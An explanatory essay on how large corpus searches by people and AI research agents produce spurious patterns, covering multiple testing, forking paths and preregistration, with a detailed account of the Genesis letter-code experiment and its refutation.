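# Guarding AI Research Agents Against Spurious Patterns in Large Bodies of Text and Data

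## How searching a large corpus produces false patterns

A corpus is a large body of text or data that someone searches for patterns, such as the letters in an archive, a century of newspapers, or the answers to a national health survey. A spurious pattern comes from chance or from the way the search was done, and does not hold in fresh data. A corpus contains a great many of them. People have mistaken such patterns for messages before, most famously in the Hebrew letters of Genesis and in the plays of Shakespeare, though they searched far more slowly than a machine now can. A research agent is an AI system, usually a large language model with access to a database or a programming environment, that chooses and runs its own searches or analyses and reports what it found. The overseer is the person or institution, such as a journal editor, a company or a regulator, that has to decide whether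 to believe the report. Much of the overseer's difficulty is statistical, and the statistics long predate language models.

### The p-value and repeated testing

Most claims to have found a pattern in data rest on a p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), guidance from the American Statistical Association, describes this as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The model is usually a "null hypothesis" that there is no effect. Suppose a word appears more often in women's letters than in men's, with a p-value of 0.03. If women and men used the word equally often, a gap at least this wide would appear in 3% of such samples. The statement warns against the common misreading that the pattern has a 3% probability of being an accident. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant"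 when p is below 0.05. A researcher who tests a single effect that does not exist will therefore report a finding about one time in twenty.

The chance of at least one false finding grows with each additional test. The statistician Martin Bland works through the arithmetic in *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction*, a section of a medical statistics textbook. When no effect exists, a test at the 0.05 threshold correctly gives a non-significant result with probability 0.95. The probability that all results are correct falls to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 for two independent tests and 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 for twenty, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false finding in twenty tests. With 100 tests, that chance is 99.4%, and the expected number of false findings is about five. For k independent tests at a threshold α, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

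A simulated medical trial shows how convincing such a finding can look. *Multiple significance tests* (1995), a note in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how Lee and colleagues randomly split the records of 1,073 past heart patients into two imaginary "treatment" groups. Survival did not differ between the groups, as one would expect. Then they subdivided the patients by the number of diseased vessels and by how the heart contracted. Among the patients with the worst prognosis, survival differed significantly between the two groups. A doctor could easily have explained the result by supposing that the better treatment helped the sickest patients most. The trial had only six subgroups, which is enough to produce a false finding about a quarter of the time, while a corpus tagged by author, decade and genre has hundreds.

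The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Bland applies it to a trial of repeated ultrasound scans in pregnancy, whose published report contained at least 35 tests. More babies in the scanned group had low birth weights, with p = 0.006. Dividing the 5% threshold by 35 gives 0.0014, so the result is no longer significant.

Those 35 tests were not independent, however. They concerned the same women, and one test counted babies below the 10th centile of weight while another counted babies below the 3rd, who are also below the 10th. If the first of two overlapping tests gives no false finding, the second is less likely to give one, so the chance of at least one false finding rises more slowly than the formula implies. Twenty copies of the same test have a 5% chance of producing a false finding, the same as a single test, whereas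 twenty independent tests have a 64% chance. Searching a corpus for a word, then its plural, then the adjective formed from it falls somewhere between these two cases. The Bonferroni correction still protects against false findings here, but it is stricter than necessary and can miss real patterns. False findings still average one in twenty tests, but overlap makes them more likely to occur together. Five related searches may therefore all find a pattern because of the same accident, and an unwary reader will take them for corroboration.

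In large searches, trying to avoid even one error can also be the wrong aim. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false claims among those a procedure accepts, counting the share as zero when it accepts none. They were thinking of work such as screening chemicals for possible drugs, where a few false leads do little harm as long as they don't overwhelm the next round of tests. A procedure that holds the false discovery rate at 5% can accept a hundred candidates, about five of them false. If the corpus contains no real patterns, every accepted claim is false, so holding the rate at 5% means a 5% chance of making any claim.

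### Why counting the tests is not enough

All of this assumes that somebody knows how many tests there were. In its statement, the American Statistical Association therefore asks researchers to disclose every hypothesis they explored and every p-value they computed. Andrew Gelman, a statistician on the committee behind the statement, agreed but thought the request too weak. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, Gelman (2016) objected that a valid p-value also depends on which analyses the researchers would have done had the data been different.

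Even a single test can produce a false pattern if the researcher chooses it after seeing the data. Suppose a historian suspects that seventeenth-century English pamphlets mention comets more often in the years before a war. After glancing at the counts, the historian includes "blazing star", a phrase writers of the time also used, and sees mentions rise over the ten years before each war. The historian runs one test, on that comparison, and gets p = 0.03. If the counts had been different, the historian might have excluded "blazing star" as too poetic, or rejected the ten-year range because it reached back into the previous war. Each of these decisions is defensible. Three choices of spelling and phrase, three date ranges, and the option of leaving out almanacs already give the historian 18 ways to do the study.

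An analysis path is a complete set of choices (data, definitions, method, test) that leads from the corpus to a reported result, and the search space is all the paths that someone could have taken and defended. If the 18 paths were independent, and if the first glance always led the historian to one that worked, the chance of a false finding would be 60%. The paths overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower, though still above 5%. The historian can honestly report running only one test, and cannot calculate the true figure because it depends on the choices they would have made if the counts had been different.

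Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, put this in notation. Let y stand for the data, φ for the analyst's choices and T for the test. An analyst who fixes the choices in advance computes T(y; φ). A "fishing" analyst computes T for many different φ and reports the best. The historian runs only one test, but the choices depend on the data, which makes it T(y; φ(y)). The standard p-value calculation assumes that φ would stay the same if the study were repeated on other possible data, but under forking paths it would have changed. The change can be innocent, as in the example Rubin (2017) gives in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, where a researcher transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample but would have left it alone in another.

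Researchers who face this criticism tend to answer that they had their hypothesis beforehand and tested only that. The psychologists Beall and Tracy gave this answer about a study which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Gelman and Loken believed them, but replied that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. An effect for red alone or pink alone would also have suited the theory. They also pointed to a similar study, on fertility and voting, published in the same journal in the same year. Beall and Tracy had compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while the voting study compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and dropped the rest. Both teams found significant results. The different date ranges show that the choice was open and that "standard practice" in the field did not settle it. They do not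 prove that either team would have switched its dates had the data gone the other way, which nobody can observe directly.

A p-value is itself a statement about data that never occurred, so anyone who relies on one has already accepted the kind of reasoning used to fault people for analyses they never ran. Gelman and Loken concede that such criticism can look unfair.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much flexibility in collecting and analyzing data raises the rate of false findings. They called the decisions a researcher makes "researcher degrees of freedom": when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, which groups to compare, and which variables to control for. They then simulated 15,000 experiments on random numbers, where any finding is false by construction. Choosing between two related outcome measures, or their average,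 raised the rate of false findings from 5% to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group when the first test was not significant raised it to 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to account for gender raised it to 11.7%, and having the option to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. A researcher who used all four freedoms would get at least one false finding in 60.7% of experiments.

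They also ran a real experiment on 20 students. After they adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who had heard another song (p = 0.040). A song cannot change a date of birth, so the method had to be at fault, even though psychologists commonly took each of its steps.

The simulated researcher in that paper tries several analyses and reports one that works. Gelman and Loken's analyst may run only one, but the danger for a reader of the published result is much the same. Gelman and Loken nonetheless came to regret terms such as "fishing", "p-hacking" and even "researcher degrees of freedom", because researchers who know they did not try many analyses feel accused and conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them.

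### Exploration and confirmation

Looking at data for patterns is still useful. Gelman and Loken say of their own applied work that they could never have formulated its most important hypotheses ahead of time. The remedy is to separate exploration from confirmation. In exploration, an analyst searches for hypotheses and may follow any pattern that seems interesting. In confirmation, the analyst tests a hypothesis that is already fixed, on data that was not used to form it. Forking paths mislead readers when an analyst presents an exploratory finding with a p-value that only confirmation could justify.

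Two methods keep the activities apart. A holdout is data that the analyst keeps unseen during the search and uses only to test its result. The historian could have set aside half of the pamphlets, chosen "blazing star" and ten years using the other half, and then run that one comparison on the half set aside. Preregistration means fixing the hypothesis and the analysis, and depositing them where others can check them, before seeing the results. In the notation above, preregistration replaces φ(y) with φ.

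Gelman and Loken describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl tried to replicate their own finding before publishing it. They had found a large and significant relation between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual judgment task. They then drew a large new sample and fixed the procedure and analysis in advance. They estimated that the new study had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect if it was as large as it had first appeared. The replication's p-value was 0.59. A pattern can therefore fail to hold in new data even when it is supported by a theory, a large effect and a significant result, though a single case cannot show how often this happens.

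Preregistration and holdouts are both harder to use on an existing corpus than in a laboratory. Psychologists can recruit more students, but no one can gather more wars, as Gelman and Loken note, or more books by a dead author. They add that preregistration is close to meaningless for public data that researchers already know well. This problem is probably worse for a language model than for a person, since the model may have seen a famous text, and much of the commentary on it, in training. A holdout from such a text would not really be unseen. A holdout also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the historian's comparison fails on the reserved pamphlets and the historian then tries five years instead of ten, those pamphlets have become part of the search.

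### What a research agent adds

In *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to a searchable collection of 69 English texts, about five million words and punctuation marks, and told it only to investigate intensifiers, words such as "very" and "really". The agent repeatedly proposed a hypothesis, wrote a query to test it, read the counts, and then either refined the hypothesis or branched off to another. It began with four hypotheses and added a fifth, that the use of intensifiers depends on the type of text, after finding unexpected distributions. In Gelman and Loken's notation this is φ(y), a choice that depends on the data. Such choices are a proper part of exploration, and the pattern may well be real, but the counts that suggested it cannot also serve as its independent test.

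Agents that analyze tables of numbers read the dataset's documentation, write and debug the code, choose the measures and draft the report, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which defines a "fork" as a choice with two or more defensible options. An agent that also uses a language model to read or label texts faces more forks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the prompt, the model, the settings that govern its output, the number of retries, the method of extracting answers and the measure of success. Three options for each of these six would give 729 combinations, not counting other choices such as the date range.

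People face such choices too, but they have limited time. Yu and colleagues estimate that an experienced scholar might run a dozen tests in a case study, while a richly tagged corpus offers hundreds. When there are no real effects to find, a dozen independent tests at the 5% threshold produce at least one false positive 46% of the time, and three hundred produce fifteen on average. Time hardly limits an agent. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that works on one dataset for up to 12 hours, and in an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Scientists who worked with it judged a full run equal to about six months of their own research.

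Boredom also used to limit the search. A linguist interested in change over time may reasonably not bother to break down every result by genre, period and sentiment, but an agent can do so routinely. Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it does help find real patterns. It can also produce false ones, because it repeats the subgroup search of the simulated heart trial across every label in the corpus. Cost no longer limits the search much either, since each analysis in the experiments in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) cost roughly $1.68.

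When researchers ran their tests by hand, few had time for thousands, so a reader of a scholar's article could assume that perhaps some dozens lay behind it and discount the result accordingly. Readers can't assume this about an agent's report. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, contrast data analysis with programming, where agents have been so successful. Repeated attempts at writing software weed out mistakes because each attempt either passes its tests or fails them. But repeatedly reanalysing a fixed dataset mostly produces more plausible explanations, since no new measurement comes in to rule any of them out.

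## The Genesis letter codes: how the experiment reached 1 in 60,000

In 1994 *Statistical Science* published *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* (Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg, 1994), which presented evidence that the Hebrew text of Genesis contains the names of rabbis who lived thousands of years after it was written, close to their dates of birth or death. The paper reported that chance would produce such closeness about once in 60,000 times. Others had already claimed scientific proof of hidden patterns in scripture, including Ivan Panin with multiples of seven in the Christian Bible and Rashad Khalifa with multiples of nineteen in the Quran. McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, judged that exposing the bad statistics behind those claims took only modest effort. The Genesis experiment was harder to dismiss because it had a written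 procedure, a second sample, control texts and a significance test.

### Words at equal spacing

An equidistant letter sequence, or ELS, is a word whose letters lie at equal distances in a text, ignoring spaces and punctuation. In the phrase "hidden letters", the sixth, eighth and tenth letters spell "net". A word of k letters that starts at position n occupies positions n, n + d, n + 2d and so on up to n + (k − 1)d, where d is called the skip. A negative skip means the word is read backwards, so the same three letters also spell "ten" with a skip of −2.

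Words spelled by equally spaced letters are common in a long text. Genesis has 78,064 letters in the edition Witztum and colleagues used. A five-letter word with skip d needs 4d more letters after its first, which leaves 78,064 − 4d possible starting places. Adding these up for every skip from 1 to 1,000 gives 76,062,000 places, and reading backwards doubles the number to about 152 million. If all 22 Hebrew letters were equally likely, five letters would spell a given word with probability 1/22⁵, or about 1 in 5.15 million. Any five-letter word should therefore appear about 30 times.

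Some letters are more common than others in real text, so words made of common letters appear far more often than equal letter frequencies would predict. The Hebrew word for the Torah has four letters, corresponding to T, O, R and H. If all letters were equally likely, it would appear in Genesis about 8,700 times, counting every possible skip. *The Torah Codes* (Bar-Hillel, Bar-Natan and McKay, 1998) reports an actual count of 56,769.

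One of those appearances is famous. Several decades before the experiment, Rabbi Weissmandel noticed that the first T in Genesis begins an ELS for TORH with a skip of 50. A search for any TORH at all was bound to succeed. Only the starting point and the size of the skip seem remarkable, and nobody had specified either before looking. Bar-Hillel and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to put a sensible probability on the discovery.

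In the 1980s Doron Witztum, who had a degree in physics, began to search Genesis by computer and had the idea of writing the book out as a single page of letters, with rows of any length. In rows of 50 letters, Weissmandel's TORH reads straight down a column, and letters that were far apart in the text become neighbours. Witztum noticed that words with related meanings, such as "hammer" and "anvil", sometimes appeared as ELSs in the same small patch of the page. This could also easily happen by chance. If two five-letter words each appear 30 times, their appearances can be paired in 900 ways, and a searcher can try hundreds of row lengths and any pair of words in a dictionary.

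Eliyahu Rips, a mathematician at the Hebrew University who had joined Witztum, recognized this problem and wanted a systematic test. With their programmer, Yoav Rosenberg, they compared themselves to someone who has a text in an unknown language and a dictionary covering only a few of its words. If "hammer" tends to occur near "anvil", and "rain" near "umbrella", the text probably means something, even though the reader cannot follow it. The test needed a list of related pairs chosen without regard to whether they succeeded.

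### The rabbis and their dates

The experiment used famous rabbis from a Hebrew encyclopedia edited by Mordechai Margaliot, paired with the dates of their birth or death. The first list had 34 rabbis, each with an entry at least three columns long that mentioned a date. The second list had 32, whose entries ran from one and a half to three columns. The published significance test used only the second list.

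Rabbis' names and Hebrew dates can both be written in several ways, so one rabbi could yield many pairs of words. Rabbis of this period were known by personal names, family names, acronyms and the titles of their books, often in several spellings. The second list gives each rabbi between one and eleven of these "appellations", 102 in all. Hebrew dates are written in letters, so they can appear as ELSs. Witztum and colleagues used the day and month but not the year, in three forms that roughly correspond to "May 1st", "1st of May" and "on May 1st". Matching every appellation of a rabbi with every form of his dates produced about 300 pairs. Only somewhat more than half of these gave a usable distance, because some words had too few ELSs in Genesis, or none.

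### Measuring closeness

The distance between two words is the most complicated part of the experiment. The calculation starts with one ELS for the name and one for the date, on a page with rows of a given length. Witztum and colleagues joined the page's left and right edges to avoid breaking words at the margin, so the text winds around a cylinder. They then measured three distances on its surface: f, between successive letters of the name; f′, between successive letters of the date; and l, between the closest letters of the two words. The sum f² + f′² + l² is small when both words are compact and close together.

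That sum depends on the length of the rows, so they calculated it at up to twenty row lengths for each pair of ELSs. They got these lengths by dividing each of the two skips by the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and rounding. Dividing a skip by 1 puts the word's letters directly beneath one another, as with TORH in rows of 50, and dividing it by 2 puts them two rows apart. They then took the reciprocal of each sum, so that closer pairs scored higher, and added the reciprocals.

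Of a word's many ELSs, they gave most weight to those with small skips. In their example, the ELS for "hammer" has the smallest skip of any ELS for that word in Genesis, while the one for "anvil" has the smallest in a stretch covering 71% of the book. They weighted each pair of ELSs in proportion to the length of text in which each had the smallest skip for its word. They stopped searching for a word at the skip where the expected number of its ELSs in a random text reached ten. For a five-letter word with equally likely letters, this limit is a skip of about 330.

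The last step corrects for words that score well merely because they are short or contain common letters. The program repeated the calculation with slightly uneven spacing, making each of the last three gaps in a word up to two letters longer or shorter. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 versions, including the one with equal spacing. The final distance, called c, is the share of usable versions that score at least as well as the equally spaced one. If name and date are closer at equal spacing than in any of the 124 distorted versions, c is 1/125, or 0.008. If equal spacing makes no difference, c should be about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

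Witztum and colleagues acknowledged that the idea of a code does not require these particular choices. They thought other reasonable definitions were unlikely to change the result much, and said they had fixed theirs before drawing any sample.

### Four statistics and a million pairings

The next task was to turn more than 150 distances into one number. Witztum and colleagues did this in two ways. The first statistic, P₁, depends on how many distances are 0.2 or less. If there are N distances and m of them are that small, P₁ is the probability of getting at least m successes in N independent trials that each succeed one time in five. The second, P₂, uses the product X of all the distances:

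P₂ = X × [1 + (−ln X) + (−ln X)²/2! + … + (−ln X)ᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!]

Suppose there were only two distances, 0.1 and 0.2. Both are at most 0.2, so P₁ is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Their product is 0.02, so P₂ is 0.02 × (1 + 3.91), or about 0.098. P₂ depends on every distance, especially the very small ones. P₃ and P₄ are the same two statistics, computed after removing all appellations of the form "Rabbi" plus a first name, such as "Rabbi Moshe".

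These formulas would give true probabilities if the distances were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The distances are not independent, because two pairs that share a name also share its ELSs. A small P₂ therefore shows that names and dates are close, but not how rarely that would happen by chance.

The permutation test was meant to supply the missing probability. It keeps all the names and dates but reassigns the dates among the rabbis, then recalculates the four statistics. With three rabbis there are six possible pairings, including the true one. If the true pairing had the smallest P₂ of the six, its rank would be 1/6, which is weak evidence. For 32 rabbis there are 32! pairings, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, so Witztum and colleagues compared the true pairing with 999,999 others drawn at random. They argued that if Genesis had no connection with the rabbis, the true pairing would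 be equally likely to have any rank.

The correct pairing ranked 453rd on P₁, 5th on P₂, 570th on P₃ and 4th on P₄, where only three of the 999,999 random pairings did better. Its best rank was therefore 4 in a million, or 0.000004. Because Witztum and colleagues had four chances of a good result, they applied the Bonferroni correction and multiplied this by four, which gives 0.000016, or 1 in 62,500. They rounded it to 0.00002 in their abstract, and later accounts rounded it to "1 in 60,000".

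McKay and colleagues, who rejected the codes, repeated the calculation with 200 million random pairings and got a probability even smaller than 1 in 60,000. P₄ had a rank of about 0.00000068, which, multiplied by four, is roughly 1 in 370,000.

Yet hardly anyone could have seen the effect by looking. Most of the rabbis were closer to some other rabbi's date than to their own, according to Bar-Hillel and colleagues, and the result emerged only when the program combined all the distances. The permutation test also takes one particular list of names and spellings as given, so its probability is valid only if nobody chose them with the distances in mind.

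### From preprint to publication

The history of the list and the test therefore matters as much as the arithmetic. McKay and colleagues reconstructed it from preprints, letters and a recorded lecture. Witztum disputed their account of the permutation test, and they responded with scans of the original documents, which they list in *Statistical Science publishes Bible Codes Refutation*.

The idea of using rabbis dates from about 1985. Witztum and colleagues maintained that their first experiment used all 34 rabbis, but Rips described one with "19 or 20" in a lecture that year. Their first preprint, in 1986, contained the 34 rabbis, the distance measure, P₂ and a forerunner of P₁. It had no permutation test, and it presented P₂ as a probability.

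The work reached Persi Diaconis, a Harvard statistician and accomplished magician who had studied the misuse of statistics in research on extrasensory perception. In 1986 Diaconis asked for a new experiment on "fresh famous people". He also asked for a standard test that would shift all the dates along the list by the same randomly chosen number of places and compare the distances before and after.

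A 1987 preprint included the second list but not the test. Witztum and colleagues moved the dates by one place, giving each rabbi the next rabbi's date, instead of choosing the shift at random. They again reported P₂ as a probability, 1.15 × 10⁻⁹, about one in 870 million. The later permutation test ranked the same statistic 5th out of a million. Reading P₂ as a probability had made the result look thousands of times stronger than their own published test did.

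Robert Aumann, a game theorist at the Hebrew University and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, sponsored the paper for the academy's *Proceedings* and sent it to Diaconis and others for review. (*Findings of the Committee to Investigate the Gans-Inbal Results* (Aumann and Furstenberg, 2004) reports that a committee including Aumann later ran two further tests and found no code in either.) In 1990 Diaconis proposed a permutation test that first reduced each combination of a rabbi and a date to one overall distance, so that a rabbi with eleven appellations would count no more than a rabbi with one. *Brief notes on Gans' Primer* quotes Harold Gans, a supporter of the codes, as recalling that Diaconis required a result of 1 in 1,000 or better.

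Witztum and colleagues seemed to have agreed with Diaconis on this design, but they ran the version described above, which pools all the pairs of words, and Diaconis did not notice the difference. McKay and colleagues later tried the design Diaconis had proposed and got results hundreds of times weaker. A result that much weaker than 1 in 60,000 would still pass the usual 5% threshold, but it would be far less remarkable.

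Diaconis also asked in 1990 for a third list, and Witztum and colleagues refused. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1999) observe in *Madness in the Method* that they had been willing to try their list on many other texts but agreed to only one new list. A third list would have been a more informative check than other texts, since by then everyone knew the method and could have agreed beforehand on the rules for the names.

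The *Proceedings* rejected the paper on Diaconis's recommendation, but he helped get it published in *Statistical Science*, hoping that statisticians would say publicly what they thought was wrong with it. The journal's editor, Robert Kass, wrote in an introduction that the referees were "baffled" and offered the paper to readers as a "challenging puzzle". Many people outside the profession took publication as approval. Kass explained in 1999 that none of the reviewers had believed in the codes. They had suspected a flaw but failed to find it, and nobody the journal asked would spend the time needed to reanalyse the data.

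### The case for the result

Witztum and colleagues had three good answers to the suspicion that they had searched until something worked.

The second list was the most important. It served as confirmation, in the terms of the previous chapter, after exploration on the first. They wrote that they added it to avoid "any conceivable appearance of having fitted the tests to the data". Even if they had chosen the distance measure to suit the first list, the measure and the forms of the dates were now fixed, and the encyclopedia determined which rabbis to include.

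They also had an outside scholar supply the names, the only element these rules left open. The paper credits the names to Shlomo Zalman Havlin, a bibliographer at Bar-Ilan University, "on the basis of a computer search" of a database of responsa, the written answers of rabbis to questions of religious law. In a later reply to critics, *A Refutation Refuted*, Witztum argued that Havlin could have picked names on a whim without harming the experiment, provided he did not know which ones would succeed. Witztum was right, because arbitrary choices add noise to an experiment but bias it only if they depend on the result.

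Witztum used a calculation to support the claim that Havlin worked blind. Havlin had later gone through the appellations missing from the second list and concluded that some had been left out by oversight or for reasons since forgotten. Seven of these had a suitable length and appeared in Genesis as ELSs. Adding them made P₂ about twenty times smaller, which strengthened the result. Witztum reasoned that someone who was choosing names for their success would not have left these out. The calculation counts against the idea that somebody tested every possible name and kept all the best ones. It is weak evidence against a less thorough selection, and Havlin identified the omissions in 1996, about a decade after the lists were made.

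Havlin's part in the work is also less well documented than the paper implies. In the 1985 lecture, Rips said of choosing the names, "We took every possible variation we could think of," and did not mention Havlin. The 1986 and 1987 preprints thank Havlin only for advice, and the earliest clear statement of Havlin's authorship that McKay and colleagues could find dates from about 1992. In 1996 Havlin certified that the lists were entirely Havlin's own work, but acknowledged several mistakes and a good deal of scholarly discretion. The paper's wording about a computer search led many readers to think that the selection had been mechanical. In a statement reproduced in *The Rabbis Experiment*, Witztum and Rips later conceded that this description "may be misinterpreted" and explained that an English-speaking scientist had rewritten the paper for them.

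Their remaining defence was the control texts. A control corpus is a text or data set that should not contain the claimed pattern. The researcher searches it in the same way for comparison. Witztum and colleagues used six, most of them at the request of readers and referees. One was Isaiah, and another was the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, cut to the length of Genesis. The other four were scrambled versions of Genesis. The ranks below are places among one million pairings.

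| Text | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 453 | 5 | 570 | 4 |
| *War and Peace* | 748,183 | 363,481 | 580,307 | 277,103 |
| Isaiah | 899,830 | 932,868 | 929,840 | 946,261 |
| Genesis, letters shuffled | 619,140 | 681,451 | 364,859 | 573,861 |
| Genesis, words shuffled | 883,770 | 516,098 | 900,642 | 630,269 |
| Genesis, words shuffled within verses | 321,071 | 275,741 | 488,949 | 491,116 |
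| Genesis, verses shuffled | 211,777 | 519,115 | 410,746 | 591,503 |

The true pairing did not rank near the top in any of the controls. This rules out a fault in the distance measure or the permutation test that would favour the correct dates in any text. It cannot rule out a list of names that somebody had fitted to Genesis, knowingly or not. Such a list would also do well in Genesis and fail everywhere else, which is the pattern in the table. Only new names, chosen by someone who could not know how they would perform, can separate a fitted list from a real code. The second list was supposed to provide them, so the case depended on how Havlin's appellations were chosen, and the later refutation began with that question.

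### *The Bible Code* and *Moby Dick*

Few people outside statistics and some religious circles paid attention to the puzzle until 1997, when the journalist Michael Drosnin published *The Bible Code*. The book reprinted the 1994 paper in full and became an international bestseller, but Drosnin's own method was closer to Witztum's early searches than to the experiment. He looked for striking words in the same patch of letters and read them as predictions. In the best-known example, the name of Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli prime minister, appears in the Torah with a skip of almost 5,000 letters. It crosses a phrase that Drosnin translated as "assassin who will assassinate" and the Jerusalem Bible translates as "a man … who had killed".

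Drosnin found this array in 1994 and tried to warn Rabin, who was murdered the following year. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that many Israelis already feared an attempt on Rabin's life. They also note that the warning described a danger that "can be averted", so either outcome would have confirmed it. The array does not indicate whether Rabin would be the victim or the killer. Witztum and Rips publicly disowned the book.

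Drosnin told *Newsweek* that he would not believe his critics until they found the assassination of a prime minister encrypted in *Moby Dick*. Brendan McKay, a mathematician at the Australian National University, searched the novel and published the results as *Assassinations Foretold in Moby Dick!* They include Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister killed in 1984, along with Leon Trotsky, Martin Luther King and John F. Kennedy. For King, "MLKING" appears near "TENN" and "GUN" when the text is laid out in rows of more than 26,000 letters. Such messages are harder to find in English than in Hebrew, because Hebrew leaves out most vowels and so more strings of letters form words. McKay also found Drosnin's name crossed by the words "Him to have been killed", and in *The Demise of Drosnin* he made a mock prediction that Drosnin would be killed by a nail through the heart.

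McKay's arrays discredited Drosnin's predictions, but they were not evidence against the 1994 experiment, because Witztum and colleagues already accepted that a long enough text will yield such arrays. They claimed that the rabbis' names and dates lay closer together in Genesis than would be expected by chance, and nobody had yet produced a comparable result from *Moby Dick* or any other secular book.

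## How the Genesis result was refuted

McKay and colleagues were willing to agree that the rabbis' result was not due to chance. Witztum and colleagues had looked for its source in Genesis, but McKay and colleagues looked for it in the choices behind the experiment. They asked whether the experiment's design and data collection left enough freedom to produce such a result, and whether there was any evidence that someone had used that freedom. They called the unknown process that had biased the choices towards success "tuning", a term that covers both deliberate and accidental selection, and they did not speculate about which had occurred.

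### Enough freedom

An experimenter with 16 free choices of two options each, such as whether to include a nickname or which of two accepted spellings to use, can combine them in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways. If the text contains no code and every combination gives an independent result, the chance that at least one reaches 1 in 60,000 is 1 − (1 − 1/60,000)⁶⁵⁵³⁶, or about 66%. In practice, combinations that differ by one nickname share almost all their data, so 16 choices would usually give a lower chance. But the Genesis experiment offered far more than 16. McKay and colleagues found more than twice as many appellations for the rabbis as the experiment had used.

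Because P₂ multiplies the distances together, an experimenter could judge each name by itself and keep the ones that lowered the product, without having to try thousands of combinations.

The result depended heavily on a few names. When McKay and colleagues removed the four rabbis who contributed most, none of them especially important historically, it weakened from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. One appellation out of 102 strengthened the result by a factor of 10, and the five most influential together strengthened it by a factor of 860. Removing the strongest contributors would weaken any result, so these figures are not evidence of tuning. But they do mean that a few favourable spellings could turn an unremarkable result into an astonishing one.

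Witztum and colleagues had more freedom in choosing dates than the 1994 paper implied. They replaced some of the encyclopedia's dates with ones from other sources and dropped others as disputed, but kept at least two disputed dates and at least two that were probably wrong. For the 15th and 16th of a month, they used both the normal Hebrew form and one so obscure that few non-scholars have seen it. Without the obscure form, the second list's result would have been about five times weaker.

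### The *War and Peace* list

Bar-Natan and McKay then used this freedom openly. They looked for appellations that would make the second list of rabbis succeed in the same stretch of the Hebrew *War and Peace* that had served as a control text. They didn't change the distance measure or the wording of the dates, and made only small corrections to the choice of rabbis. They kept 83 of the original appellations, dropped 20 and added 29. Many of the changes replaced one valid spelling with another. For instance, they spelled "Oppenheim" with two copies of the Hebrew letter yod instead of one.

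Bar-Hillel and colleagues report that the correct pairing ranked 12th among ten million, or about one in a million. The same list produced nothing of interest in Genesis. Defenders of the codes had often argued that the first list left too little room for anyone to fit the second, and this demonstration refuted that argument. Bar-Hillel and colleagues acknowledged that it could not prove that anyone had fitted the Genesis list.

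Witztum replied that the new names broke the rules behind Havlin's lists. But Havlin first set out most of these rules in a 1996 letter, nine or ten years after the lists were made, so nobody can tell whether the rules guided the choice of names or were devised afterwards to justify it. Witztum also applied the rules unevenly. He rejected some of the new names as unusual but defended an original name that was a signature from a single edition of one book.

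*Concerning Witztum's response to our article* quotes another of Witztum's objections, that the man who had prepared the list was no expert in rabbinical bibliography. McKay denied that this man had prepared it. Menachem Cohen, a Bible scholar at Havlin's university, compared the two lists and saw "no essential difference" between them. A rabbi who inspected both lists called them "equally appalling".

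According to *Codes in War and Peace* (2001), a reply to Witztum, three spellings of the name Zacut in the original list greatly helped the result, omitting two other names made no difference, and some decisions hurt it. A list can therefore contain unhelpful choices and still succeed because the other choices are biased.

### Changing one choice at a time

McKay and colleagues used what they called the study of variations to look for evidence that tuning had occurred, which is harder to show than that it was possible. They looked for choices in the 1994 experiment that seemed arbitrary, changed them one at a time, and recorded whether the result became stronger or weaker. If Witztum and colleagues had chosen blindly, about as many of their choices should have been unlucky as lucky.

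Suppose 18 of 20 choices turn out to be favourable. If each choice were a coin toss, with heads as favourable, there would be 190 ways to get exactly 18 heads, 20 ways to get 19, and one way to get 20. The chance of at least 18 favourable choices would then be 211/2²⁰, or about 0.0002.

One arbitrary choice was the limit on skips, set at ten expected ELSs per word, since Witztum and colleagues said they chose it only to save computing time. Bar-Hillel and colleagues tried other limits on the second list and recorded where the correct pairing ranked among a million.

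| Expected number of ELSs | 2 | 5 | 10 (used) | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the correct pairing | 210 | 55 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 159 |

McKay and colleagues also tried 67 other formulas for the distance between two words, and none improved the result of the permutation test for either list. The second list's result would have been five times stronger if Witztum and colleagues had divided each skip by the whole numbers from 1 to 5, instead of 1 to 10, when choosing row lengths. But only a small fraction of all the variations strengthened the result, and most of those did so only slightly.

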